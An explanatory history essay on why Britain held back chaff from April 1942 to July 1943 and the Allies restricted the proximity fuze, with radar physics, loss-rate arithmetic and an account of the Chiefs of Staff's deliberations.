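# Holding back chaff and the proximity fuze for fear the enemy would copy them

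## The choice between using a secret weapon and saving it

The Allies delayed or restricted the use of chaff and the proximity fuze in the Second World War because commanders feared what the enemy would learn from them. Chaff, which the British code-named Window, is strips of foil or metallised paper that aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. A proximity fuze detonates a shell when it senses a target nearby, and the Americans gave it the cover name VT, for "variable time". Either device could save lives only if the Allies used it, but the enemy could then observe its effects, perhaps recover pieces, and build his own or work out a defence.

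Britain came close to dropping chaff over Germany in April 1942 but waited some sixteen months, until the night of 24 July 1943, when bombers raiding Hamburg released it for the first time. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says Britain held back because it feared that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, would copy the strips and use them against British radar in its own raids. The museum adds that Germany had thought of the same device and shelved it for fear that the British would use it against German radar.

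The proximity fuze went into action sooner than chaff, but only in some places. The first shells left for the Pacific in late 1942, and on 5 January 1943 the American cruiser USS Helena used them to shoot down a Japanese dive bomber, their first such success in combat according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons. At first, gunners could fire the fuze only over deep water, where a dud (a shell that fails to explode and can be recovered and examined) would sink out of reach. The Allies were worried because the British had themselves taken apart a German magnetic mine that fell into their hands, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, an entry in a hobbyist database. The fuze was not allowed in ground fighting until 1944, according to We Are The Mighty, a popular military site. This was restricted use, meaning use only in places or by people from whom the secret is unlikely to escape,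 whereas Britain kept chaff in store.

Bomber Command, led by Sir Arthur Harris from February 1942, was the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that bombed Germany. Fighter Command defended Britain and used radar-carrying fighters at night, so German chaff would have directly hampered it. The Chiefs of Staff were the professional heads of the British navy, army and air force, who sat as a committee and answered to the prime minister, Winston Churchill. They and their American counterparts formed the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the shared war. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of a history of the RAF, describes how in June 1943 the Combined Chiefs made the German fighter force the first target of the American bombers in Britain.

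### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up whatever bounces back. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the delay t between pulse and echo gives the distance d:

d = ct / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 microseconds comes from something 30 kilometres away. The operator finds the direction by turning a narrow-beamed aerial until the echo is strongest. He sees only a mark on a tube, and infers an aeroplane from the mark's strength and movement. Anything else that reflects radio waves well enough will also make a mark.

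Radars with shorter wavelengths, and so higher frequencies, can separate objects more finely. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) puts the main German early-warning radars between 90 and 120 megahertz, or wavelengths of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 metres. British night-fighter radars went from 1.5 metres in 1940 to 10 centimetres by 1942. Because each type of radar works in its own band, a countermeasure that defeats one type may not affect another.

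Radar's developers knew about countermeasures from the start. When Robert Watson-Watt of Britain's National Physical Laboratory proposed a screen of radio stations to detect aircraft in February 1935, his paper also indicated how to counter the technique if an enemy adopted it. The first trial, which used a BBC transmitter at Daventry, detected a Heyford bomber at only eight miles. British coastal stations were soon detecting aircraft reliably at up to 100 miles, and German engineers had working radar sets before the war.

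### German night defences before July 1943

Bomber Command flew at night because its daylight raids had suffered ruinous losses. On 18 December 1939 an experimental German radar called Freya detected 22 Wellington bombers 114 kilometres short of Wilhelmshaven, and German fighters shot down twelve of them. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Sebastian Cox discusses this raid alongside an earlier one that lost five of its twelve aircraft. Fighter pilots could seldom find a bomber unaided in the dark, so from 1940 General Josef Kammhuber built a system to guide pilots to within sight of one.

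By 1942 the system, which the Germans called Himmelbett, divided the approaches to Germany into "boxes" of airspace, each with its own radars, controller and night fighters (aircraft that hunt bombers in the dark). The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the Canadian official history of the air war, sets out the sequence:

1. Freya gave early warning and passed the bombers' course and height to two shorter-range, more precise radars called Würzburgs.
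2. One Würzburg followed the German fighter, which was circling a beacon. The other followed a single bomber.
3. Plotters turned both tracks into coloured dots on a translucent screen, and a controller watching the screen radioed courses, speeds and heights to the fighter pilot.
4. The controller brought the fighter slightly below the bomber and about a mile behind it.
5. The fighter's radar operator then took over with Lichtenstein, an airborne set with a range of between two hundred yards and two miles, and guided the pilot until he could see the target.

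If the fighter reached the edge of its box before it could attack, the pilot had to turn back to his beacon and let the bomber go. Until the fighter was within a few hundred yards of the bomber, every step of the interception depended on someone reading a radar echo correctly.

A Himmelbett controller could handle only one interception at a time, which was enough while bombers straggled across singly over several hours. British intelligence had worked out this weakness by May 1942, and on the night of the 30th Harris sent 1,047 aircraft to Cologne in a stream no more than twenty miles wide. The stream crossed only eight Himmelbett boxes, and German controllers managed twenty-five interceptions while hundreds of pilots and radar operators elsewhere had nothing to do. Bomber Command lost 41 aircraft, or 3.9 per cent, a lower rate than usual for a cloudless moonlit night. The last and densest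 wave lost 1.9 per cent.

The Germans also used Würzburg radar to aim the guns and searchlights over the target. Once one beam caught a bomber, others swung onto it to form a cone, and the gunners fired into it. A Canadian pilot over Dortmund in April 1942 saw a cone of about seventy-five lights reaching above 15,000 feet. Concentrating the bombers also helped against the radar-directed guns, Cox explains, because each gun had less time to engage successive targets.

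It did not help enough. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks* gives Bomber Command's loss rate for 1942 as 4.1 per cent, with no improvement in the first quarter of 1943, and reports 550 German night-fighter pilots at work by that July. A crew's tour was normally thirty operations, and if each carried the same 4.1 per cent risk, the chance of completing all thirty was about 28 per cent (0.959 to the power of 30). The value of a device that cut losses by even a quarter has to be judged against those odds.

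### Why timed shells rarely hit

An anti-aircraft gunner is very unlikely to hit a bomber directly, so he tries to burst a shell close enough for the fragments to damage it. Before the proximity fuze, this required a timer. Instruments estimated where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived, and the crew set the fuze to the expected flight time before loading and firing.

If a shell needs fifteen seconds to reach a bomber flying at 200 miles per hour, the bomber covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, and any turn, climb or change of speed after the gun fires makes the predicted position wrong. Even if the prediction is perfect, a timer that runs a tenth of a second fast makes a shell still moving at 300 metres per second burst 30 metres short. Errors in the estimated range and in the timer add to any error in pointing the gun.

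Radar improved the aiming and ranging of anti-aircraft guns. A Fighter Command despatch in The London Gazette records that the number of rounds needed to bring down one aircraft at night fell quickly in early 1941, as radar sets became available. But the shells still used time fuzes, which had to be set before firing. General Sir Frederick Pile, who led Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command, reported in The London Gazette (1947) that a fuze-setting machine introduced on the 3.7-inch gun in 1943 raised the rate of fire by about 50 per cent, and later versions by more than 250 per cent, with a great gain in accuracy. Those figures suggest how much setting fuzes by hand had slowed the guns and reduced their accuracy. Pile had 2,635 heavy guns by June 1944, most of them 3.7-inch.

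The proximity fuze made it unnecessary to set a burst time before firing. The shell burst when it passed near the aircraft, so gunners no longer had to get the timing right as well as the direction. According to NavWeaps, the cruiser USS Cleveland destroyed three radio-controlled target drones with the new fuze in a test, and the squadron that owned them refused to send any more; no gun had ever hit one of its drones before. That earlier record means little without a count of the shells that previous crews had fired.

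### Imitation and countermeasure

Using a secret weapon can backfire in two ways. The enemy can imitate it by building and using the same device. German bombers might drop foil over London, for example, leaving British night fighters to chase false echoes. The enemy can also adopt a countermeasure, which is a change in equipment or tactics that makes the device less effective. In August 1942, for example, the Germans began to jam Gee, the radio navigation aid that large numbers of British bombers had used since March.

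Copying and countermeasures were both familiar by then. The Germans had tested a Gee set from a bomber that came down in their territory, and Bomber Command had learned from the Luftwaffe that incendiaries destroy more of a city than high explosive alone. A countermeasure could also be a tactic rather than a device, like the tight bomber stream over Cologne, which was aimed at Himmelbett, the German night-fighter control system.

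Countermeasures and imitation are worth separating because they do different amounts of harm. A countermeasure removes some or all of the weapon's benefit. At worst, the first user ends up roughly where he started, after a period of success, but has lost the chance to surprise the enemy at a better moment. Imitation can leave him worse off than if he had never used the weapon, because the enemy can now use it against him. A commander who fears only countermeasures therefore has to decide when to use the weapon, while one who fears imitation may have reason not to use it at all.

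An enemy can defeat a device that he could never manufacture. This worry arose early with the proximity fuze. WW2DB reports that the fuze's developers found it easy to defeat, and that Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, had this discovery guarded more closely than the fuze itself because he believed the American military would never use the fuze if they knew. If the account is right, he kept the risk from the people who would have had to weigh it.

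### Five questions

Whether to use or hold back a weapon the enemy could copy depends on five questions, and most of the answers are different for chaff and the proximity fuze.

1. Does the enemy already know? Secrecy protects only what he lacks, and there are degrees of knowing: a general idea, a tested principle, a device in production. The idea of a proximity fuze was in the air well before the weapon was. Sir Hugh Dowding, the former head of Fighter Command, wrote in a despatch of August 1941, which The London Gazette later printed, that such a fuze would be ideal for rockets fired from fighters, with timed fuzes to serve until somebody developed one. Nor does it settle the matter if the enemy does know. He may be holding back out of the same fear, in which case the first use removes his reason for restraint.

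2. What does use reveal? Foil falls to the ground in bundles, and anyone who finds a strip can measure it. A fuze that works destroys itself, so the design escapes only through a dud or a captured store. Results give something away too, for instance when anti-aircraft fire suddenly becomes far more deadly.

3. How long is the copying time, the interval between exposure and the enemy's use of his own version in useful numbers? During that interval the first user has exclusive use. Understanding a device is only the beginning of making it. Lichtenstein was ready for testing in the early summer of 1941, yet apart from six successes in trials it brought no victory until June 1942, a delay that the Government of Canada's history puts down partly to the weakness of German industry in vacuum tubes. Foil strips contain no tubes. The radio proximity fuze does.

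4. Which side would suffer more if both had the weapon? For chaff this depends on who is sending more bombers and whose defences lean harder on radar, and neither stays fixed. On 29 December 1940 German bombers started nearly 1,500 fires in London. In July 1943 Bomber Command could send 791 aircraft to Hamburg in a night. An answer that was sound when the weapon went into store may be wrong a year later, so somebody has to keep asking.

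5. How soon will a countermeasure appear? A short useful life can be an argument for saving the device until a few weeks of advantage would count most, such as an invasion. It can also be an argument for getting on with it, if lives are being lost every week in the meantime. With Gee the Air Ministry chose to get on with it: its directive of February 1942 built the new bombing campaign around the device while expecting the Germans to jam it within six months.

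## How foil strips blinded a radar, and what dropping them revealed

Britain was still building its first chain of radar stations in 1937 when people began suggesting ways to fill a radar screen with false echoes. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, thought of scattering tinfoil strips from aircraft. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, recalls putting the idea to the Air Defence Research Committee, whose experts were doubtful, and nobody tested it until early 1942. Greenhill and Valentine, in *Producing 'Window' in WWII*, instead credit the idea to R. V. Jones, the physicist whose job was to anticipate Germany's use of science in war. Gerald Touch, a radar researcher, suggested in 1937 that wires hanging from balloons or parachutes might have the same effect. Since several people in Britain had reached the idea within months, the Germans were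 likely to think of it before long.

A decoy smaller than an aircraft can give as good an echo if it is the right length. The doubts were still reasonable, because Churchill writes that it seemed at first that a decoy would have to be as large as an aircraft.

### Why a short strip gives a large echo

A radio wave pushes the free electrons in metal back and forth, and the moving electrons send out radio waves of their own, some of which return to the radar as an echo. In a narrow strip, each surge of current runs to the end and bounces back. If the strip is half a wavelength long, the round trip is one full wavelength and takes one full cycle, so the returning surge arrives in step with the next push. This makes the current build up, an effect called resonance, and the strip re-radiates strongly.

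The German Würzburg radar worked at about 560 megahertz. Its wavelength λ, and the length L of a strip to match, were therefore:

λ = c / f = 300,000,000 / 560,000,000 ≈ 0.54 metres

L = λ / 2 ≈ 0.27 metres

A strip of 27 centimetres became a standard British length, though accounts range from 25 to 30. The Royal Air Force Historical Society gives 30 centimetres by 1.5 for the strips that bombers dropped on Hamburg, and puts Würzburg at "around 500 MHz", for which 30 centimetres is half a wavelength. Bournemouth University's *Radar 'jamming'* gives ten inches by an eighth of an inch. The variation probably reflects both different batches and rounding. Balleri and Butters measured short copper wires in *Measurements and analysis of the radar cross section of chaff dipoles* (2024) and found that the echoes peaked at frequencies 10 to 14 per cent lower than the half-wavelength rule predicts.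 This shift favours the shorter strips against Würzburg and the longer ones against Lichtenstein, the night fighters' own radar, which worked at about 490 megahertz.

### How many strips make a bomber

Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area called the radar cross-section. This is roughly how large an object would have to be to return that much signal if it scattered everything that hit it equally in all directions. For a half-wavelength strip lying parallel to the wave's electric field, Balleri and Butters give a peak value of 0.86λ². Strips tumbling through the air point in many directions, so their average is lower. *Bistatic Radar Cross Sections of Chaff* (Peebles, 1983) cites two early calculations of this average, 0.153λ² and 0.158λ².

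A rough check supports those figures. The echo falls off approximately as the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the strip and the field, because misalignment weakens both what the strip picks up and what it sends back. Averaged over all directions, that factor is one fifth, and one fifth of 0.86 is 0.17. The echo from a half-wavelength strip actually falls off slightly faster with angle, which lowers the result towards 0.15.

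For Würzburg, λ² is about 0.29 square metres, so a strip has an average radar cross-section of about 0.044 square metres. A strip measuring 27 centimetres by 2 contains 0.0054 square metres of foil, so its cross-section is about eight times its area on average and about 46 times at its best angle.

The number of strips N needed to imitate an aircraft of cross-section σ is then:

N = σ / 0.15λ²

An aeroplane's echo varies widely as it turns, so the formula can give only a rough number of strips. If a four-engined bomber has a cross-section of 40 to 80 square metres, the formula gives about 900 to 1,800. A British bundle held 2,000, with a combined cross-section of about 88 square metres. According to the Historical Society's journal, that many strips looked to Würzburg operators like one heavy bomber, which is about as close to the calculation as could be expected.

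The spare strips were useful because strips that stay stuck together add little to the echo, and strips that float too close together interfere with one another. Peebles puts the safe spacing at two wavelengths, a little over a metre here, and says that an average spacing of 0.4 wavelengths can reduce the echo by up to half. A cloud of 2,000 strips has to be about 13 metres across to space them a metre or so apart. Churchill describes clouds "several yards across", so a fresh bundle probably gave somewhat less than its full echo until it had spread further.

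Greenhill and Valentine give a much lower number, a few hundred strips for a Lancaster, the main British heavy bomber. They report Jones's rule that one strip reflects as much as a square metal sheet with sides half a wavelength long. Such a sheet, facing the radar, has a cross-section of πλ²/4, or 0.79λ², which is close to the maximum for a strip and about five times a strip's average. Three hundred strips would therefore be enough if they all lined up with the field, but they do not. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, gives 240 strips for a Blenheim, a much smaller twin-engined bomber, which is easier to believe.

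### The trials of 1941 and 1942

Joan Curran, a physicist from the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, carried out chaff trials at Swanage on the Dorset coast in late 1941 and early 1942, according to Purbeck Radar, a local history site. She worked under Robert Cockburn, who led countermeasures work at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the government's radar laboratory. One early version was a sheet the size of a notebook page, which could also have served as a propaganda leaflet. The eventual version was a strip of foil about 25 centimetres long and one or two wide. Bournemouth University says chaff was originally meant mainly to deceive anti-aircraft guns on the coast, in case radar was aiming them.

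Churchill credits the trials of early 1942 to Derek Jackson, a leading spectroscopist who had joined the RAF and flown in night fighters, and says that Lindemann instigated them. Jackson later took a leading part in the search for a defence against German chaff. Churchill's account and Purbeck Radar may be describing separate tests. Researchers also found that paper metallised on one side, the kind used to wrap chocolate, reflected well enough at the right length, so they did not need solid metal.

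An earlier attempt shows how much depended on the length of the strips. Weapons and Warfare describes a bomber crew who threw out aluminium strips over Benghazi, in Libya, and saw no change in the defences. The strips were 18 inches long, a size the crew had copied from some special aerials on their own aircraft. If Würzburgs were aiming the guns, that was far too long. In February 1942, raiders carried off parts of a Würzburg from the French coast, which gave the British a better guide to the right length than their own aerials.

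### What happened after a crewman threw out a bundle

The RAF Museum's *Window Bundle* describes how a crewman ripped the bundle open with a string and threw it out of the aircraft. Over Hamburg, crews dropped one bundle a minute, which is consistent with the totals for the first night. The Science Museum Group's *Specimens of radar-jamming foil (window)* quotes the historian Alfred Price's figure of 92 million strips, weighing forty tons. That is 46,000 bundles of about 0.9 kilograms each, or 58 for each of the 791 bombers, enough for about an hour at that rate.

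The strips lost the aircraft's speed almost at once and then fluttered down. Balleri and Butters give 0.3 metres per second as a typical rate of fall for the hair-thin fibres of modern chaff. The wartime strips were heavier, at nearly half a gram each, and a rough drag estimate suggests they fell at over one metre per second. At that rate a bundle dropped from 5,000 metres would take about an hour to reach the ground, spreading and drifting with the wind.

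A single bomber flying at 200 miles per hour and dropping one bundle a minute would have left a line of false echoes more than five kilometres apart, with itself at the head. Crews were protected mainly by flying through foil that others had dropped, so the aircraft at the front of the stream benefited least. The Historical Society's journal cites Price's calculation that 700-odd bombers dropping chaff would have looked like 11,000 aircraft. That is about fifteen echoes for every real bomber, which implies that each cloud returned a useful echo for about a quarter of an hour.

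On the ground, a radar operator who was used to seeing one spike for each aeroplane now saw spikes all along the line, and looking harder did not help him tell them apart. A radar with a pulse of two microseconds merges everything within 300 metres of range into a single echo, so a bomber passing close to a cloud of foil disappeared into it. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official American account of radar countermeasures, compares the effect to a smoke screen. If a Himmelbett controller's Würzburg operator followed the wrong spike for half a minute, the fighter was sent after foil instead of a bomber.

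### Telling foil from an aircraft

Foil strips drift with the wind, so they move much more slowly than a bomber. In ten seconds, a bomber flying towards the radar at 200 miles per hour closes the range by about 900 metres, while strips in a wind of 15 metres per second move 150 metres. An operator who watched every spike for long enough could therefore pick out the bombers by their speed. Churchill makes this point but adds that it would be very difficult in the few minutes available.

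A machine could in principle do it faster. An echo from a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency, and the shift (the Doppler effect) is:

Δf = 2v / λ

where v is the speed towards the radar. At Würzburg's wavelength the bomber gives a shift of about 330 hertz and the drifting foil no more than 56. Modern radars use this difference routinely, and the Germans soon began building attachments that worked on the difference between moving and stationary targets. The method fails when an aircraft flies across the beam, because its range is then hardly changing and it looks as still as the foil.

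### Why ten-centimetre radar promised to cope better

The echo of a tuned strip grows with the square of the radar's wavelength. A strip tuned to Fighter Command's older 1.5-metre sets would have a cross-section of about 0.34 square metres, so about 260 would equal the 88 square metres of a British bundle. A strip tuned to the newer 10-centimetre sets has a cross-section of only 0.0015 square metres, so the same echo takes some 58,000 strips, or 225 times as many.

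The weight of foil an attacker had to carry grew less than that, because shorter strips are lighter. If width and thickness stay the same, 225 times as many strips weigh 15 times as much. Long strips would also have been of some use against the new sets, because a strip also resonates when its length is a multiple of half the wavelength, though each strip's echo at 10 centimetres would still be small.

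The newer sets had a second advantage, a narrower beam. The width of a beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish 70 centimetres across, which fits in an aircraft's nose, gives a beam of about 10 degrees. At 1.5 metres, the same beam would need an aerial more than 10 metres wide. The radar in older fighters therefore picked up foil across a wide area of sky, while the newer sets could be pointed at a small part of it. This gave reason to expect the newer sets to perform better, but Fighter Command wanted evidence before it stopped objecting to chaff.

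### What one drop gave away

The American report of 1945 says that the foil was still "cluttering up the fields of Germany". Anyone who picked up a strip could double its length to get the wavelength of the radar it was meant for. The Germans already knew their own wavelengths, but they learned from a 27-centimetre strip that the British knew Würzburg's too. They could also compare the strips with their radar operators' reports to see what the foil was for and how well it worked.

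Using chaff only over water, as the Allies first did with proximity fuzes, would not have kept it secret. German operators would still have seen their radar screens fill with echoes, and engineers who had already thought of foil could have guessed the cause without a sample.

To use chaff against the British, the Germans had to find the wavelength of a British radar, halve it and cut foil to that length. Finding the wavelength required only a suitable receiver, and the Joint Board notes that a radar with a range of 70 miles could easily be heard well over 100 miles away. For the 1.5-metre sets, half the wavelength was 75 centimetres, and the strips that German bombers eventually dropped were 80 centimetres long. An American press report in Heinl Radio News Service's *Heinl radio business letter* (1945) called chaff the "simplest device ever invented for interfering with radar detection".

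Foil and scissors were enough for a trial, but a long campaign required mass production. Greenhill and Valentine say that the Sun Engraving Company, a magazine printer, fed reels of foil weighing about a ton through a rotary press and cut it into strips. Britain eventually needed 1,000 million strips a month, according to the Historical Society's journal, and the Joint Board says that the United States tripled its production of aluminium foil and used three quarters of the capacity for chaff. Those quantities supplied fleets of many hundreds of bombers, but at the Hamburg rate, a German raid by fifty aircraft would have needed about two and a half tons.

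## Why Britain kept chaff unused from April 1942 to July 1943

The Chiefs of Staff agreed in April 1942 that Bomber Command could use chaff, but then changed their minds. Webster and Frankland (1961) traced the argument through the participants' minutes and letters in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the official history of the bombing campaign, and clearly thought Britain had waited too long. Churchill, who made the final decision, thought the timing was about right.

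### Permission given and withdrawn

Lord Cherwell, formerly Frederick Lindemann, raised the objection that stopped chaff in 1942, although he was one of the people who had thought of it. He had suggested the idea in 1937 and pressed for the trials. After the Chiefs of Staff approved its use, he pointed out that foil would affect the radar sets carried by night fighters, including British ones, as well as those that aimed anti-aircraft guns. If German bombers copied the device, Fighter Command might lose its ability to find them in the dark. The Chiefs then withdrew their permission.

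Fighter Command had good reason to worry about the Germans copying chaff. Sir Sholto Douglas, who took charge of the command in late November 1940, wrote in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) that the night bomber was the most urgent problem facing the air defences at the start of that month. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's journal, Alfred Price describes the night defences of summer 1940 as "weak to the point of impotence". Radar-carrying fighters had since improved the defences, and Douglas did not want to give the Germans an easy way to undo that improvement. According to Churchill, Fighter Command wanted the secret kept at least until somebody found an antidote, with no fixed deadline.

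The secret was already getting out. Bomber Command had come so close to using chaff that people throughout the RAF were gossiping about it, and soon afterwards the Daily Mirror printed a cartoon that drew on the idea. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed completely. Webster and Frankland doubt that this could have kept the secret from the Germans for long. They also call the decision to withdraw permission to use chaff "surprising", because it denied the British bomber force a tactical advantage for fear of a much weaker German one.

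### Tizard's argument that the secret was out

On 24 October 1942 an Air Scientific Intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle of chaff. A week later Sir Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser who had guided the early development of British radar, wrote in a memorandum that the report completed the case for using chaff immediately.

Tizard was right that Britain could no longer protect the idea by keeping foil in store. But Douglas's fear still applied if the Germans knew about foil, because they might be holding back for the same reason as the British and stop doing so after the first British raid with it. Göring had forbidden anyone to mention the device, although the British learned this only after the war. The report even gave Douglas's argument some support, since an enemy who already understood the principle could respond sooner.

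The more important comparison was between the harm German bombers could do once both sides were using chaff and the number of British bombers it would save. The people arguing about chaff in 1942 do not seem to have put figures on either, but they had figures for both by March 1943.

### The meeting of 4 November 1942

Sir Charles Portal, who as Chief of the Air Staff was responsible for both Bomber Command and Fighter Command, called a meeting about chaff for 4 November 1942. Douglas attended and repeated his objections, but Tizard was absent. Harris, whose crews stood to gain most, sent Air Vice-Marshal Saundby in his place, and Saundby did not press for chaff. He said that Bomber Command was already putting three hundred or more bombers an hour over the target, and that this concentration was disrupting the German defences considerably. With nobody arguing for chaff, those present postponed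 its use again.

Saundby's point was true, but it was a poor reason not to use chaff. A bomber gets most of its protection from foil dropped by other aircraft, so a dense stream makes chaff more effective. Concentration was also not keeping losses down. Bomber Command lost aircraft on 4.1 per cent of its sorties in 1942. The rate was 4.7 per cent (872 aircraft from 18,506 sorties) in the Battle of the Ruhr, its campaign against Germany's main industrial region between March and July 1943.

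Webster and Frankland find Harris's apparent indifference hard to explain. They suggest that he may have preferred to wait for the spring because he had missed the main bombing season of 1942. Harris wrote in his memoirs that "in 1942 I was certain that the time had come to take such risks", but he did not send anyone to say so in November.

Harris had been looking for other ways to protect his crews, and in October 1942 he suggested to Douglas that some Mosquito fighters, which were fast enough to catch German night fighters, might fly among the bombers. Fighter Command began systematic operations of this kind only in June 1943, and it used the much inferior Beaufighter. The Beaufighters carried Serrate, a receiver that picked up the German fighters' radar and showed the direction it came from. By early September they had set out 233 times and Serrate had picked up German radar about 1,180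 times. Only twenty combats followed, and the crews claimed thirteen aircraft destroyed.

Another proposal was to have the bombers' gunners open fire more readily. Air Vice-Marshal Cochrane, who argued for this in July 1943, expected them to hit some other British bombers but doubted "whether that would matter very much". Bomber Command was already flying feints and jamming the German controllers' radio. Chaff was the most promising measure it had not yet tried.

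### The Air Staff's estimate of March 1943

The Air Staff set out the case for chaff in a memorandum of 28 March 1943, a few weeks into the Battle of the Ruhr. They attributed 70 per cent of losses to enemy action to night fighters and 30 per cent to anti-aircraft guns. They thought that radar-controlled fighters caused about half of the losses to fighters, and that guns using radar caused about two thirds of the losses to guns. Chaff might put both out of action. The Air Staff concluded that it would probably save 35 per cent of the aircraft that the Germans were shooting down, which they put at 1.7 per cent of all sorties.

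Those figures do not add up as Webster and Frankland print them. The share of losses due to radar is:

fighters: 0.70 × 1/2 = 0.35

guns: 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20

total: 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55

If chaff made every radar useless, it should therefore have saved 55 per cent of the aircraft being lost, not 35. The second half of the claim, a saving of 1.7 per cent of sorties, is consistent with the lower figure. If that was 35 per cent of losses, total losses were about 4.9 per cent of sorties, close to the rate in the Ruhr. Preventing 55 per cent of losses would have saved about 2.7 per cent of sorties.

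There are two likely explanations for the 35 per cent saving. It equals the share due to radar-controlled fighters, so the Air Staff may have left the guns out of the final sum. Or they may have started from 55 per cent and cut it by about a third because they did not expect chaff to work perfectly.

The discrepancy matters because Webster and Frankland criticise the estimate for "astonishing defects", saying the Air Staff assumed that radar-controlled fighters and guns would achieve nothing once the bombers dropped foil. That criticism would be fair if the Air Staff had claimed 55 per cent, but not if they lowered the figure to allow for partial success. If they instead forgot the guns, they made one optimistic error and one pessimistic one. Either way, 35 per cent was less extravagant than the criticism implies.

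Others made similar estimates. B. G. Dickins, of Bomber Command's Operational Research Section, said on 2 April that chaff might save one in three of the aircraft then being lost to the enemy. Churchill remembered his experts being convinced that it would save more than a third. Cherwell was less hopeful. Nobody had yet tried chaff against the German defences in a real raid when they made these forecasts. In the four months after the first drop, Bomber Command's loss rate fell by only about an eighth, although its bombers were flying further into Germany on many nights.

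### How many bombers Germany had left

The Air Ministry also had estimates of what the Luftwaffe could send against Britain. In June 1943 it revised them sharply downwards. These are the figures that Webster and Frankland give, in aircraft:

| German effort against Britain | Estimate around March 1943 | Estimate in June 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, single maximum effort | 150–200 | 75–100 |
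| Long-range bombers, three or four nights | 50–75 | 30–40 |
| Long-range bombers, sustained steadily | 20–25 | 10–15 |
| Fighter-bombers, single maximum effort | 60 | 20–25 |
| Fighter-bombers, three or four nights | 40–50 | 15 |
| Fighter-bombers, sustained steadily | 10–15 | 5–10 |

Bomber Command flew an average of about 140 sorties a night during the Battle of the Ruhr, including nights when it did not fly. The Germans could sustain 30 to 40 a night with both types of aircraft together by the March estimate, and 15 to 25 by the June estimate. Bomber Command's largest raid of the period, on Dortmund on 23 May, involved 826 aircraft. The Germans' greatest possible effort was at most 260 by the March estimate and 125 by the June estimate.

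The real gap was wider, because many of the German aircraft were fighter-bombers while most of the British ones were heavy bombers. So even in March, Britain had far more to gain from chaff than Germany did, unless chaff helped a German bomber many times more than it helped a British one.

### Strips of the wrong size

Portal called another conference for 2 April 1943. This time Harris came himself, and Fighter Command, now under Air Marshal Leigh-Mallory, sent a deputy. Harris warned that his losses would rise without chaff. The conference agreed to recommend that Bomber Command start using it on 1 May.

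It also discovered that Bomber Command could not have used chaff that week even with permission, because the factories were making too little of it and the strips were the wrong size. Webster and Frankland do not give the size, but the mistake was potentially serious because the strips had to match the wavelength of the German radar. A year had passed since the first approval. While the Chiefs of Staff forbade the use of chaff, there was little pressure on anyone to check that the stock would work.

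The Ministry of Aircraft Production reported that an automatic launcher would not be ready until October 1944, eighteen months away. Until then, a member of each bomber's crew would have to throw the bundles out by hand, which would take up almost all of his time. The conference did not treat the missing launcher as a reason to wait. Portal authorised Harris to make private arrangements for producing launchers, while others worked to increase the supply of strips and correct their size.

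It is hard to say how much of the sixteen-month delay was due to these failures. They did not cause the postponements of 1942, which came from fear of German retaliation. But even if Britain had decided to use chaff earlier, the bombers might not have had usable foil straight away. A trial with badly cut strips could have protected nobody, like the strips thrown out over Benghazi, and still revealed the idea to any German who had missed it.

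### Waiting for Sicily

The Chiefs of Staff did not accept the date of 1 May. By mid-May they had decided that chaff must wait until after the Allied invasion of Sicily. For security reasons they did not record the decision in the usual way, and Webster and Frankland trace it through a note dated 14 May from one officer to another.

The planned invasion of Sicily was a new and stronger reason to fear that the Germans would copy chaff. In January 1943 the British and American Chiefs confirmed that the landings would take place in July (Worrall 2023, *Enough to be Seen to be Onside but Hardly Substantial?*). The outline plan for the air operations appeared on 3 April, the day after the London conference had recommended using chaff from May. The Axis had 1,560 aircraft on Sicily, of which 810 were German. That total does not separate bombers from other types, but it was several times what the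 Germans could send against Britain. An invasion fleet off a beach is also easier to find than a factory in a blacked-out city, and its defenders would need radar to see attackers coming at night. If British use of chaff over the Ruhr in May led the Germans to use it over the landing beaches in July, the results might be much worse than some additional bombing of London.

Bomber Command suffered the losses caused by this precaution, though it took little part in the invasion. The planners wanted it to attack the cities of northern Italy, but its headquarters said that the nights would be too short for raids on Turin, Milan and Genoa until 16 August. It still made one large raid on Turin on the night of 12 July and two small ones on railway transformer stations. For the rest of those weeks it mostly bombed Germany and lost aircraft there.

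Part of the invasion plan gave Britain a reason to use chaff. Worrall explains that the planners hoped heavy bombing of Germany and occupied Europe would draw German fighters away from the Mediterranean. If chaff had made Germany's night defences much less effective, the Luftwaffe might have had to bring more fighters home. We can only guess whether it would have done so before July, and the Chiefs may reasonably have chosen not to add a new risk to the landings for a gain that might not come in time.

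By 17 June even Cherwell was beginning to accept the use of chaff. He told Churchill that "the time is rapidly approaching when we should allow it to be used", although he still wanted to protect the plans for the Mediterranean.

### The meetings of 22 June and 15 July 1943

In Churchill's account, Britain made its decision at a staff conference on 22 June 1943. He called together the heads of Bomber Command and Fighter Command, and they agreed that Bomber Command could use chaff once German imitation could no longer harm the operations in Sicily. They had guessed that the Germans must have thought of chaff too. But the German bomber force was shrinking while the British one grew, so they expected to gain more than they lost. The conference also gave the highest priority to developing and fitting countermeasures in Britain.

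The agreement only partly met Fighter Command's old demand, because work on an antidote was unfinished. The agreement was also less of a turning point than Churchill suggests, since the Chiefs had already made Sicily the condition in May. The sharply reduced estimates of German bomber strength reached Portal on 23 June, one day after the conference.

Webster and Frankland's account of the decision skips the June conference and goes straight to a meeting on 15 July, which Churchill doesn't mention. The two accounts are compatible. In June Churchill and the commanders agreed on the principle and the condition. The landings began on 10 July, and five days later the Chiefs of Staff advised using chaff as soon as the invasion was safely under way. A date still had to be set and one more objection overcome.

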